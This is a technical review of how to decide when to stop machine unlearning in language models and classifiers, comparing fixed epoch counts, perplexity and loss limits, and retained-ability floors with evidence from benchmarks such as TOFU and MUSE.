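# When to Stop Unlearning: Fixed Epochs, Perplexity Thresholds, Validation Accuracy and How They Fail

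## Why unlearning has no natural end

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if certain examples had never been in its training data. *SoK* (Ren, Xing et al., 2025), a review of unlearning for large language models, traces much of the demand to law. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased, and copyright holders such as the New York Times have sued over the use of their articles in training. Training stores part of this material in the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so deleting the original files does little for either party and the developer has to change the weights.

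The forget set contains the examples whose influence the developer wants to remove. The retain set contains the training examples on which the model should behave as before. The standard of success is the retrained model, which starts from the same point and goes through the same training without the forget set. Ren and colleagues write the task as a minimisation problem, where the goal is to find the output distribution closest to the retrained model's among all those a method can reach.

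Unlearning aims to match a classifier retrained without the removed data, which may still get much of that data right. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) trained image classifiers on photographs of ten celebrities, then tried to remove a hundred photographs of one of them. The original classifier made no errors on those hundred. The retrained classifier got only 15.3% of them wrong, because it had seen other photographs of the same person. An unlearning method that pushed the error to 100% would therefore miss the target by almost 85 points, while leaving the original classifier unchanged would miss it by 15.3. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles, the retrained classifier's error on the removed images was 19.3%.

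### The missing reference

Deciding when to stop would be easy with the retrained model at hand, because a developer could compare against it after every step and stop at the closest match. But a developer who had the retrained model would simply release it. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out in *MUSE* that unlearning exists because retraining costs too much, especially when deletion requests keep arriving. Golatkar and colleagues add that the retained data may no longer be available by the time someone asks for a deletion. Outside auditors are in a worse position because they have no access to proprietary training data at all.

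For these reasons, Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) conclude in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* that the retrained model cannot serve as a direct reference for large language models. They propose instead the looser goal that the model should no longer memorise the forget set and should preserve everything else. This goal sets no numerical threshold for "no longer memorise", so it doesn't determine when to stop unlearning.

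### A loss with no turning point

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss on a passage is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each correct token, and perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 0.99 has a loss of about 0.01 and a perplexity of 1.01. If it gives each one a probability of 0.01, the loss is 4.6 and the perplexity is 100. Both measures use teacher forcing, which means that the model receives the true preceding tokens at each position, even if it would have written different ones. They therefore measure the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens of an existing text, which may not match what it writes on its own.

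Ordinary training has a stopping signal that takes little compute. The developer sets some examples aside and measures the loss on them during training. This held-out loss falls while the model learns patterns that carry over to new examples, and rises once further training only fits the peculiarities of the training examples. Early stopping means keeping the version of the model from around the point where the held-out loss is lowest.

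Unlearning has no loss curve that shows when to stop. The forget set was itself training data, so its loss starts very low, and every step that works raises it. At some point the loss reaches the value it would have in a model retrained without the forget set, but nothing in the curve marks that point. Held-out loss can show that general ability is suffering, but it can't show that unlearning is complete, because a run that has done no damage may also have removed nothing.

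Gradient ascent is the simplest unlearning method, and many others build on it. Training takes small gradient steps that lower the loss, and gradient ascent takes the same kind of step on the forget set with the sign reversed. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) states that ascent on the forget set is not the inverse of the original training, so a hundred ascent steps cannot be expected to undo a hundred training steps. The original steps mixed the forget set with the rest of the training data, and later steps changed the weights further, so ascent from the final weights does not retrace the path.

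### What happens to one token

Take a single position in a forgotten passage. The model computes a score, or logit, for each candidate token, and turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. If z is the logit of the correct token and p its probability, then

log p = z − log(sum of exp(zⱼ) over all candidates j).

When we differentiate with respect to z, the first term gives 1 and the second gives exp(z) divided by the sum, which is p. So the derivative of log p is 1 − p. For any wrong candidate j, the first term drops out and the derivative is −pⱼ.

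Ordinary training raises log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct token. Each step raises that token's logit in proportion to 1 − p, so training on the token nearly stops by itself as p approaches 1. Gradient ascent on the loss lowers the same logit, also in proportion to 1 − p. The push is therefore weak while the model still has the token memorized (0.01 at p = 0.99) and approaches full strength once the token is forgotten (0.99 at p = 0.01).

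As a toy example of the timing, suppose there are only two candidate tokens and each step changes the logits directly, with a step size of 0.1.

| Probability of the correct token | Loss | Strength of the push | Steps from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | start |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.1 | about 460 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.5 | about 50 |
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 0.9 | about 16 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.99 | about 13 |
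| 0.001 | 6.9 | 0.999 | about 12 |

For most of the run, hardly anything seems to happen. Then the token's probability falls from one in two to one in a hundred within thirty steps, and each further tenfold drop takes about a dozen more, without end. A developer who saves a checkpoint every hundred steps could easily miss the whole interesting range. The exact counts should not be applied to real models, where all tokens share the same weights and common optimisers rescale the gradient. The slow start and sudden fall, however, come from the 1 − p term and do not depend on the toy model.

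The loss also rises past the value for complete ignorance, which is about 10.4 for a model that guesses uniformly from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Gradient ascent does not slow down there, and at a loss of 20 the model assigns the correct tokens probabilities far below chance.

In *Stable Forgetting*, Garg, Saratchandran and colleagues (2025) trace the same gradient back into the network. As all the probability moves to one wrong token, the gradient on the logits stays bounded away from zero. For a feedforward network, they prove that if the loss grows without limit, so do the logits, and either the last layer's weights grow without limit or its gradients do at some steps. The theorem assumes that the loss grows without limit, and real runs end after finitely many steps, so it shows only that nothing in the loss holds the growth back.

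Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, report that general ability collapsed within tens of steps under pure gradient ascent. Collapse is the usual term for losing abilities unrelated to the forget set, often until the model's output is empty or repetitive. Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, attribute it partly to the loss having no upper bound and partly to the ordinary words, such as "the" and "is", that make up most of a forgotten passage. The model needs these words just as much for the retain set, but ascent lowers their probability along with that of the name or address meant to be removed.

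The gradient difference method limits the damage by combining gradient ascent on the forget set with descent on the retain set, but it doesn't supply a trustworthy end point. The combined objective is still unbounded, because the forget term can improve without limit while the retain term can't fall below zero, and Garg and colleagues found that the weights still grew excessively. Yin and colleagues ran gradient difference on three sizes of Llama 3 and measured the gap in log probability between the correct token and its strongest rival. In the two smaller models, the gap stayed above the level of a model that had never seen the forget set. In the largest, with eight billion parameters, it fell below that level, but the model's general ability was severely damaged. Other methods change the objective itself, using losses whose gradient shrinks as forgetting proceeds, but these raise separate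 questions.

### Too little, too much

A run can therefore under-forget, by stopping while the model still retains what it learned from the forget set, or over-forget, by continuing past the point where the model would match a retrained one. On the hundred celebrity photographs, the retrained model's error was 15.3%. When Golatkar and colleagues fine-tuned the model to raise its loss on those photographs, the error was still 0% at the end. When they instead deleted the person's class from the final layer, the error was 100%.

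Over-forgetting can expose the forget set as well as make the model worse. Membership inference tests use a model's behaviour to predict whether an example was in its training data, usually on the basis that models assign unusually low loss to examples they were trained on. These tests are usually scored by AUC, which here is the chance that the test ranks a random example from the forget set as more likely to be training data than a random unseen example, meaning a similar one never used in training. An AUC of 0.5 means that the test cannot separate the two groups, which is roughly what one would expect of a retrained model. Under-forgetting leaves the forget set with lower loss than the unseen data and moves the AUC towards 1. Over-forgetting gives the forget set *higher* loss and moves the AUC towards 0, but an attacker can reverse the ranking, so an AUC near 0 exposes the forget set as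 much as an AUC near 1.

An abnormally high loss can therefore reveal that data was deleted. Golatkar and colleagues call this the Streisand effect, after the singer whose lawsuit over a photograph of her house made the photograph famous. In one experiment, they tried to make a classifier forget images by fine-tuning it on random labels for them. A model retrained without those images is less confident about them than the original was, but its confidence varies from image to image, as it does for any new picture. The fine-tuned model's outputs on the forgotten images were all close to chance, so anyone looking at its confidences could have identified those images.

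Golatkar, Achille and Soatto later turned the idea into a two-sided test in *Forgetting Outside the Box* (2020). They trained an attacking classifier to tell retained images from test images by how spread out the model's output probabilities were, then applied it to the forgotten images. The attack should succeed exactly as often as it does against the retrained model. If it succeeds more often, the data are not forgotten, and if it succeeds less often, there may be a Streisand effect. Lee and colleagues illustrate the risk with a diagnostic model trained on the records of patients with some disease. If the model reveals that a certain patient's record was among them, it has linked the patient to the disease, even if it can no longer reproduce a line of the record.

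### Two benchmarks and five answers

Much of the evidence on stopping comes from two public benchmarks. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) consists of 200 invented authors with 20 question-and-answer pairs each, written by GPT-4 so that no model could have learned the facts elsewhere. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 200 authors, make it unlearn 2, 10 or 20 of them, and compare the result statistically with a model trained only on the remaining authors. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto testbed for language models.

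MUSE, a benchmark by Lee and colleagues, uses real text from BBC news articles published after August 2023 and from the Harry Potter books, for which the retain set is pages from a fan encyclopedia. Its six criteria are verbatim recall, factual recall, privacy leakage, preserved ability, performance on larger forget sets, and performance under repeated unlearning requests. Privacy leakage is the relative gap between the unlearned model's AUC and the retrained model's.

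Both benchmarks are small enough for researchers to train the reference model, so a stopping rule may do well on them partly because that model is available, which it isn't for a deployed system.

Developers and researchers have proposed five main ways to decide when to stop. The simplest is to run a fixed number of epochs, or passes through the forget set. Another is to stop when perplexity, loss or lost ability reaches a set limit, as MUSE does in its own experiments. A developer can also stop when the forgotten data look like unseen data, or rewrite the training objective so that it stops driving further forgetting at the intended point. The last is to use a mathematical proof to set the number of steps in advance.

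## Running a fixed number of epochs

The developer picks the number of epochs before the run and keeps whatever model comes out. This rule requires no unseen data, attacks or evaluation during the run, so the only computation is the updates. Anyone with the same code and random seed can reproduce the stopping point. When researchers compare methods, fixing the number of epochs in advance also keeps them from training their preferred method for longer or choosing the step where it happened to score best.

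Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, built a common software framework for nine unlearning methods and three benchmarks, including TOFU and MUSE. Users set the number of epochs in a configuration file, along with the learning rate. To compare eight methods fairly on TOFU, Dorna and colleagues gave each one 27 tuning trials. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, set 5 epochs for gradient ascent and 20 for most other methods on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes. They reduced the 20 epochs to 10 on a second image dataset.

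The amount of training in an epoch, however, depends on the size of the dataset and the batch size. In one experiment, Dolgova and Stich deleted 250 images, half the training pictures of couches. Five epochs of gradient ascent on those images took 1.8 seconds, while twenty epochs of ordinary fine-tuning took 159 seconds because each epoch went through the nearly 50,000 retained images. If the whole forget set is in one batch, ten epochs are ten weight updates. With TOFU's largest forget set, which has 400 questions, and batches of 32, ten epochs are 130 updates.

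### When the count hardly matters

Some methods settle early, after which the exact number of epochs makes little difference. Dolgova and Stich show this for their method, Local Teacher Distillation. They train a small "teacher" model on the retained images that most resemble the deleted ones, then use it to estimate the probability that each deleted image belongs to each class. They train the main model to reproduce those probabilities while continuing to train it on the retained images. In their epoch-by-epoch measurements, accuracy on the retained and test images levelled off within a few epochs, while accuracy on the deleted images fell quickly and then stayed level.

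The method settles because it has a fixed target. If the model gives a class probability p and the teacher gives it q, the gradient of the forget-set loss with respect to that class's logit is p − q, which vanishes once the two agree, so extra epochs then change little. But the teacher's predictions may differ from a retrained model's. In the couch experiment, the unlearned model still recognised 53.4% of the deleted images, against 47.4% for the retrained model. When Dolgova and Stich deleted 90% of the couches instead of half, the unlearned model recognised fewer than the retrained one, 11.4% against 17.2%.

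Other methods converge to the wrong solution. Dolgova and Stich analyse unlearning by random labels in logistic regression, a simple two-class model, and prove that a run taken to convergence drifts on average towards a fifty-fifty guess on every example. Researchers usually stop such runs after a few epochs, and this limit keeps the model from reaching that point.

Gradient ascent doesn't settle at all. For linear regression with one deleted example, Dolgova and Stich derive the prediction error on that example after t steps:

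error after t steps = (1 + 2η‖x‖²)ᵗ × starting error,

where η is the learning rate and ‖x‖ is the length of the example's feature vector. Suppose 2η‖x‖² is 0.1. Ten steps then multiply the error by 2.6, and doubling the learning rate raises that to 6.2. The prediction for any other example shifts by an amount proportional to this growth factor minus one, multiplied by that example's overlap with the deleted one. Language models are not linear regressions, but the formula makes it plain that "ten steps" means very little without the learning rate and the data.

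Researchers who fix the number of epochs therefore tune the learning rate, and choosing that rate replaces much of the decision about when to stop. Dolgova and Stich searched learning rates for gradient ascent from one millionth to one hundredth. Among the settings that kept enough accuracy on retained images, they chose the one with the lowest accuracy on the deleted images. The chosen model still recognised 68.6% of the deleted couches, compared with 47.4% for the retrained model. It recognised only 66.6% of the couches it was supposed to keep, compared with 99.7% for the retrained model. With fewer epochs, it would presumably have recognised more of the deleted couches, and with more epochs, fewer of the retained ones.

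### Ten epochs on eight kinds of text

*Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Jang, Yoon and colleagues, 2022), an early paper on the subject, provides the clearest test of whether the same number of epochs works for different kinds of text. The researchers applied gradient ascent to the 1.3-billion-parameter version of GPT-Neo, an openly released model family. For each run, they drew eight passages from one of eight kinds of training text and ran exactly ten epochs. They averaged the results over five draws. Each epoch was a single update because the batch held the whole forget set.

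To measure how much memorized text remained, they gave the model longer and longer openings of a passage and let it continue each one. Extraction likelihood is the average share of ten-token sequences in those continuations that also occur in the true remainder of the passage. It was 5.68% for text the model had never seen. They measured general ability as average accuracy on nine standard language benchmarks, which was 49.8% before unlearning.

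| Kind of text | Extraction likelihood before | After ten epochs | Change in benchmark accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | 77.3% | 0.0% | −0.4 |
| Software licences | 75.8% | 0.0% | −1.0 |
| Program code | 63.9% | 0.6% | −1.1 |
| Legal text | 60.4% | 12.1% | −1.1 |
| Books | 70.2% | 0.0% | −1.9 |
| Web pages | 67.8% | 0.0% | −2.0 |
| Medical papers | 71.8% | 0.0% | −2.8 |
| Patent backgrounds | 59.4% | 0.0% | −4.5 |

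Ten epochs worked well for the emails. They were too few for the legal text, since the model still reproduced about twice as much of it as it would of unseen text, and probably too many for the patents. Losses on some benchmarks were also larger than the average of 4.5 points. Accuracy fell from 56.6% to 45.9% on a set of easy science questions and from 57.4% to 44.7% on predicting the last word of a passage.

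Legal text and patents began at almost the same extraction likelihood but ended up at opposite extremes, so the starting values would not have predicted the difference. Jang and colleagues observe that text with a regular pattern, such as lists of email addresses or code, tended to cause less damage than plain prose, but they leave the explanation to later work. Setting a separate number of epochs for each kind of text might help a little, but it wouldn't be enough, because both the damage and the time needed varied from passage to passage in ten further runs that each removed a single passage.

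The number of epochs needed also depends on the model and the size of the request. When Jang and colleagues removed 32 passages at once, continuing until the model treated them like unseen text, the smallest GPT-Neo (125 million parameters) needed 17.2 epochs on average, the 1.3-billion-parameter model 13.8 and the 2.7-billion-parameter model 10.8. Removing 128 passages at once did substantial damage at every model size, while removing them in four successive groups of 32 did almost none. The later groups took much less time than the first, so a developer who gave every deletion request the same number of epochs would run too many on the later ones.

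These models are small and old, so their epoch counts don't apply to current systems. The variation in those counts is harder to dismiss, because it appeared within one model at one learning rate.

### More epochs can mean less forgetting

A fixed number of epochs would be easier to defend if extra epochs always brought more forgetting, since a cautious developer could then run longer and accept some damage. Tsiolakis, Perifanis and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating the Defense Potential of Machine Unlearning against Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) by attacking the model after every epoch of a thirty-epoch run. They used two image datasets and two tabular datasets, with a simple, an intermediate and a complex classifier for each. The forget set was 20% of the training data. They measured how accurately the attack told forgotten examples from unseen ones, where guessing would score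 0.5.

The table shows results for SCRUB, which trains the model to match its original version's outputs on the retain set and diverge from them on the forget set. Purchase-100 contains shopping records, and Texas-100 contains hospital records.

| Data | Classifier | Attack accuracy on the forget set over thirty epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase-100 | simple | falls to 0.50 at once, then climbs to about 0.54 |
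| Purchase-100 | intermediate | stays near 0.635 for 12 epochs, drops at epoch 13, ends near 0.565 |
| Purchase-100 | complex | moves between 0.79 and 0.806 with no trend |
| CIFAR-10 | simple | stays near 0.83 for 20 epochs, then drops to nearly 0.55 |
| CIFAR-10 | intermediate | falls from 0.75 to about 0.60 in five epochs, then to 0.575 |
| CIFAR-10 | complex | declines steadily from 0.875 to about 0.835 |
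| Texas-100 | complex | rises from 0.786 to nearly 0.792 by epoch 15, then returns to about where it began |

On the shopping records alone, a developer would want to stop the simple classifier around epoch 2 and the intermediate one somewhere after epoch 13, and would have no reason to stop the complex one at any particular epoch. A fixed run of ten epochs would go past the best point for the simple classifier and end before anything had happened to the intermediate one.

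Tsiolakis and colleagues recommend stopping the simple Purchase-100 run at its low point, epoch 2, before the rebound. This advice calls for caution because attack accuracy on the *retain* set also fell to 0.50 at that epoch, then climbed to about 0.58. The low point may therefore reflect a general disturbance that flattened the model's confidence everywhere, so that the attack could no longer recognise even the data the model was still training on. Continued training on the retain set would then restore the difference between training data and unseen data, and the forgotten customers could become recognisable again because they resemble the retained ones. The attack curves alone can't show whether this happened.

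Some of the changes are also tiny, such as the rise of 0.006 on the hospital records. Tsiolakis and colleagues deliberately overtrained their classifiers, until training accuracy exceeded test accuracy by about 30 points, to give the attack a strong signal. The timings may differ for a model that isn't overtrained.

Running too long did more obvious harm in another study. Tsiolakis and colleagues applied gradient ascent to a simple model that classifies faces by age group. At epoch 22, the attack recognised forgotten faces with an accuracy of 0.75 and retained ones with 0.90, the same as at the start. By epoch 29, these accuracies had dropped to 0.478 and 0.65. The researchers conclude that the model had lost part of its predictive ability.

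### Choosing a checkpoint afterwards

The usual fix is to keep the preset number of epochs but save a checkpoint after each one, test every checkpoint, and release the best. Tsiolakis and colleagues recommend testing at every epoch for this reason.

Storing the checkpoints is the smaller problem. A model with eight billion parameters takes about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so ten checkpoints from each of 27 tuning trials would fill about 4.3 terabytes. A developer can avoid most of this by testing each checkpoint as it is saved and keeping only the best so far.

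Testing can take far more compute than the unlearning. The extraction measure that Jang and colleagues use requires 190 continuations for one passage of 200 tokens. Testing 32 passages therefore requires about 6,000 continuations after each epoch, and an epoch in their set-up is one weight update. The attack that Tsiolakis and colleagues use needs five additional models with the same architecture as the target, trained on similar data so that the attacker can learn to tell members of the training set from non-members. Training five such models could easily take more compute than the single retraining that unlearning is meant to avoid.

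The developer then has to decide what "best" means. Comparison with the retrained model would settle this, but nobody has that model outside a benchmark. Dorna and colleagues left privacy measures out of their tuning because those measures require either a retrained model or suitable unseen data. They selected settings by how little of the targeted data the model retained and how much general ability it kept.

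This choice favours over-forgetting. On Dorna and colleagues' scale for forgetting, where 1 means no memory of the forget set remains, the retrained model scored only 0.31, because a model that has never seen a text can still guess parts of it. Gradient difference scored 0.97 after tuning and kept most of the model's general ability, at 0.79 on a scale where the original model scored 1. Its privacy score was 0.003, against 1 for the retrained model. Dorna and colleagues attribute this to excessive forgetting, and argue that privacy depends on stopping once the model has returned to its "default" behaviour. They were choosing between tuning trials, but a developer who ranked the checkpoints of one run by forgetting and general ability would have the same problem.

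Choosing a checkpoint by its score on the final test introduces a different error. The lowest of thirty noisy readings is low partly by luck, so a fresh attack will tend to do better than the reported one. Tsiolakis and colleagues identified good stopping epochs by looking back over the same attack curves that they used to measure success. Their results show that a better stopping point existed, but not that a developer could have found it. To get an unbiased estimate, a developer would have to choose the checkpoint on one part of the data and test it on another.

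Widely spaced checkpoints can also miss the best point to stop. In the run on faces, attack accuracy on the forget set fell from 0.75 to 0.478 between epochs 22 and 29, so a developer who saved every tenth epoch would have no model from that stretch. Saving more often helps only if the run produces a good model at some point, and the couch experiment may well never have produced one.

### Comparing methods at equal retained ability

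Researchers who compare methods have a related difficulty. Two methods stopped after the same number of epochs will often differ in both respects, with one forgetting more and the other keeping more ability, and then neither is clearly better. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, get around this by blending weights after the run has ended. They compute

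blended weights = (1 − α) × original weights + α × unlearned weights,

where α = 0 gives back the original model and α = 1 the fully unlearned one. They then look for the largest α at which the model keeps a set share of its original score on the retain set. Once every method has roughly the same retained score, only the forgetting remains to compare.

The score is extraction strength, which depends on how much of an answer the model has to see before it can reproduce the rest word for word. A score of 0.77 means the first 23% of the answer is enough. Wang and colleagues considered tuning each method to equal retained ability instead, but small changes in settings altered the results sharply, and even intensive tuning often failed to restore the lost ability. Blending gave smooth control, needed no second run, and worked the same way for every method.

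Before blending, gradient ascent seemed to forget the most on TOFU, with extraction strength near zero on the forget set, but its score on the retain set was also near zero. Wang and colleagues then blended the Llama-2-7B models for the task of forgetting 5% of the data. Gradient ascent now scored 0.70 on the forget set, barely below the original model's 0.77, so almost all of its apparent forgetting disappeared once it had to keep its other abilities. A variant that penalises changes in the model's output on the retain set scored 0.10. The methods were only approximately matched, since their retain-set scores on this task ranged from 0.71 to 0.78.

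Blending solves the problem of gaps between checkpoints, because α can take any value between 0 and 1 and the developer only has to store two sets of weights. It also doesn't require a retrained model. Wang and colleagues suggest that blending could help in practice as well as in evaluation, since it can restore the general ability of a model that plain gradient ascent has ruined.

The rule doesn't define how much forgetting is enough. It fixes the retained ability and counts lower extraction strength as better without limit, so it would rank a retrained model below one that has forgotten more. It also restores part of the original weights, along with any information about the forget set they still contain.

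The length of the run still matters with blending. Blending searches only the straight line between the original weights and the final weights, so a run that ends elsewhere gives a different line. Wang and colleagues tried early stopping with the penalised variant and blended the results as before. On the 5% task, the forget-set score improved from 0.095 to 0.023 and the retained score rose from 0.72 to 0.79. On the 10% task, the forget-set score improved only from 0.28 to 0.22. On the 1% task, it worsened from 0.05 to 0.10, although the model kept more of its ability.

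## Stopping at a limit on perplexity, loss or lost ability

A developer can also measure the model during unlearning and stop when the measurement crosses a limit. A floor on forget-set loss ends the run once the model predicts the forget-set text poorly enough. A ceiling on retain-set loss ends it once the model predicts the retained text noticeably worse than before. A floor on retained ability ends it once a test score, such as accuracy on questions about the retain set, has dropped too far.

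Checking the two loss limits takes almost no extra computation, because gradient ascent already computes the forget-set loss at every step and gradient difference computes both losses. A floor on forget-set loss also gives different methods the same stopping point. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Can It Be?*, set the floor at 1.0 for image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, where random guessing among the ten classes gives a loss of 2.3. They then compared how many epochs each method needed to reach it and how well the model still did on the retain set.

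Test scores take more computation, because a language model has to write out its answers, but they better reflect what users would notice. All of these limits also let the run's length vary with the data. In the experiments by Jang and colleagues, ten epochs were too few for legal text and probably too many for patents, and a limit could have stopped the two runs at different points.

Only the floor on forget-set loss concerns forgetting, however. The other two limits only detect damage.

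### A floor on retained knowledge

The stopping rule in the MUSE benchmark relies on retained ability. Lee and colleagues ask the model questions about the retain set and score how closely the wording of its answers matches the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. They stop at the first epoch in which the unlearned model scores lower than the retrained model on the same questions. If that doesn't happen within ten epochs, they keep the model from the tenth.

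They applied the rule to gradient ascent and to negative preference optimisation (NPO), a related method whose updates weaken as forgetting proceeds. They ran three versions of each method: one alone, one with continued training on retained text, and one with a penalty for changing the model's outputs on retained text. In the table, a privacy score of 0 matches the retrained model, a negative score means under-forgetting, and a positive score means over-forgetting.

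| Model | News: epoch kept | News: retained knowledge | News: privacy score | Books: epoch kept | Books: retained knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 55.2 | −99.8 | – | 66.9 |
| Retrained | – | 55.0 | 0.0 | – | 74.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 1 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 1 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent + retain training | 7 | 27.3 | 108.1 | 1 | 10.7 |
| Gradient ascent + output penalty | 10 | 44.8 | −96.1 | 5 | 37.2 |
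| NPO | 1 | 0.0 | 24.4 | 1 | 0.0 |
| NPO + retain training | 10 | 40.5 | 105.8 | 1 | 22.8 |
| NPO + output penalty | 10 | 45.4 | −95.8 | 4 | 44.6 |

By the first check, models trained with gradient ascent or NPO alone had lost all the knowledge they were meant to retain. The rule stopped training as early as it could, but no usable model remained. The news forget set has about 800,000 tokens and each update processes 65,536 of them, so an epoch is only about twelve updates. For gradient ascent, that takes roughly fifty seconds on the hardware Lee and colleagues used.

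A minimum ability score can stop unlearning only after the model has dropped below it. A developer could save the previous checkpoint and go back to it, but for these two methods that checkpoint was the original model, which had not unlearned any of the forget set.

The limit was also badly placed. On the news articles, the original model scored only 0.2 points above it, while the 95% confidence interval for each score extended more than four points in either direction. On the books, the original model was already below the limit. Taken literally, the rule should have stopped every method there after one epoch, unless unlearning had first improved the model's retained knowledge by more than seven points. Yet two methods ran for four and five epochs.

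The news results are also hard to reconcile with the rule. Three methods ran for all ten epochs and finished roughly ten to fifteen points below the limit. The rule allows this only if each dropped that far in the final epoch. Lee and colleagues may have applied the rule more loosely than they wrote it.

Even a well-placed floor on retained knowledge would not determine how much a model forgets. Three of the news models scored between 40.5 and 45.4 on retained knowledge, but two of them had hardly improved on the original model's privacy score and the third had severely over-forgotten. Gradient ascent had ruined the model whose privacy score was closest to the retrained model's.

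Lee and colleagues also tested a method that trains a copy of the model further on the forget set, then subtracts the change in weights from the original. They used the same floor to choose how much to subtract. On the news articles, the chosen model met the floor with a retained-knowledge score of 55.8. But it still reproduced the articles it was meant to forget almost as well as the original did, scoring 57.2 for verbatim recall against 58.4.

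Outside a benchmark, the developer has no retrained model from which to set the limit. The obvious substitute is a share of the original model's score, say 95%, but then someone has to decide how much lost ability is acceptable.

### A ceiling on retain-set loss

Loss can reveal damage sooner than a test score, because the developer can read it after every update. Chen and colleagues set loss limits when they trained a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to unlearn question-and-answer pairs from a variant of TOFU. The losses on the forget and retain sets both started at about 0.3, and the researchers aborted a run if the retain-set loss rose above 0.4 or the forget-set loss fell below 0.1.

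A rise from 0.3 to 0.4 looks large, but the relative change in perplexity is

exp(0.4) / exp(0.3) = exp(0.1) ≈ 1.105,

or a 10.5% increase, from 1.35 to 1.49. The model's typical probability for a correct token, taken as a geometric mean, falls from 0.74 to 0.67. The lower limit on forget-set loss catches runs that go the wrong way, since further training on retained data can make the model better at the forget set too. Chen and colleagues added both checks to save computing time, and neither one indicates success. A run that never moved either loss from 0.3 would pass.

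The ceiling seems to be a reasonable way to detect damage on this task. In a separate comparison over three epochs, SCRUB raised the retain-set loss by 0.29 and lowered the model's ability score from 0.78 to 0.58. Gradient difference raised the loss by 1.45 and lowered the score to 0.19. A ceiling 0.1 above the starting loss would have ended both runs earlier.

The perplexity limit would have missed the damage in another experiment. *Machine Unlearning of Pre-trained Large Language Models*, an anonymous conference submission, describes removing 2,000 code files from Yi-6B, an openly released model with six billion parameters. One method combined gradient ascent on those files with ordinary training on similar code. Perplexity on a sample of general training text rose only from 9.24 to 9.38, or 1.5%, but the model's success rate on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, fell from 16.5%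 to 2.4%, or from 27 problems solved to 4. Another method, which penalised changes in the model's outputs on similar code, raised perplexity half as much, to 9.31, and the model still solved 24 problems.

Perplexity is a poor measure of ability partly because it averages over every token in the text. Most general text contains no code, so a model can lose most of its programming skill without much effect on the average. A program can also fail because of one wrong token, even if the average barely changes.

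The average loss can also exaggerate damage. Suppose the model's probability for one token in a hundred falls from 0.5 to about one in 44,000, while the other 99 stay the same. That token's loss rises by 10, so the average rises by 0.1, which would take a model from 0.3 to 0.4, the ceiling Chen and colleagues used. If the token is a name that the developer wanted to suppress, the model may have lost nothing useful.

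### Predicting the damage

Loss and test scores record damage that has already happened. Chen and colleagues propose another rule that estimates, before each update, whether it must do harm. Their method requires every update to raise the forget-set loss by at least Q while moving the weights a distance of at most R. Let g_f and g_r be the gradients of the forget-set and retain-set losses, and let θ be the angle between them.

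Moving the weights along g_f raises the forget-set loss fastest. If g_r points in a similar direction, the same movement also raises the retain-set loss. To avoid this, the update can use only the part of g_f that is perpendicular to g_r, which has length ‖g_f‖ sin θ. The largest rise in forget-set loss available without harm is therefore R‖g_f‖ sin θ, and the rule stops the run when

Q > R‖g_f‖ sin θ.

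Chen and colleagues usually set Q to half the learning rate and cap the length of both gradients at 1. When both gradients are at the cap, R equals the learning rate and the run stops once the angle falls below 30 degrees. The angle tends to be smaller when the forget and retain sets are more similar. If the sets are identical, the angle is zero and no harmless update exists.

Chen and colleagues tested the rule on CIFAR-10 with a forget set drawn half from one class and half at random from the remaining images. The rule stopped the run at about the point where performance on the retain set began to worsen, though sometimes slightly after. They attribute the delay to the straight-line approximation behind the formula and suggest stopping a little before the condition holds. They also warn that small batches give noisy gradients that could stop a run too soon, and propose using a moving average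 or waiting for several positive readings in a row.

This rule detects damage better than a fixed ceiling does, because the developer doesn't have to guess an acceptable loss. But the stopping point now depends on Q. With a smaller Q, the run continues until the gradients are more closely aligned, and as Q approaches zero it stops only when they point in the same direction. The rule also identifies when further forgetting starts to do damage, which could be well before or well after the forget set reaches the loss it would have in a retrained model.

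### Choosing a perplexity target

To decide when forgetting is complete, a developer needs a target for the forget set itself. *Machine Unlearning of Pre-trained Large Language Models* bases this target on new text of the same kind. The researchers collected academic papers from August 2023, code uploaded in November 2023 and books published after 2023, and measured the original model's perplexity on them. They used these values to estimate a retrained model's perplexity on the forget set.

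| Text | Forget-set perplexity before unlearning | Target from new text | Increase needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic papers | 3.65 | 3.69 | 1.1% |
| Program code | 2.40 | 3.42 | 42.5% |
| Books | 7.62 | 10.11 | 32.7% |

The researchers kept each run to one epoch and adjusted the learning rate until the final perplexity came close to the target, rather than stopping when a run reached it. They advise searching learning rates between 0.000005 and 0.00005 in steps of 0.00001, then more finely around the best value. The same targets could serve as limits during a run, and the researchers note that the targets could also guide the number of updates.

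These figures suggest that no single perplexity limit would work for all three kinds of text. The original model's perplexity was more than twice as high on books from its training data as on code outside it. A limit of 5 would end unlearning on the books before the first update, and would push the papers and code well past their targets. A relative limit doesn't work either, since a 40% increase would be about right for the code and far too much for the papers.

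Limits also don't carry over between models. Chen and colleagues used a loss ceiling of 0.4, which suited a model they had trained for ten epochs on the same short answers. Yi-6B had a loss of about 2.2 on its sample of general text before any unlearning, so the same ceiling would have ended the run immediately.

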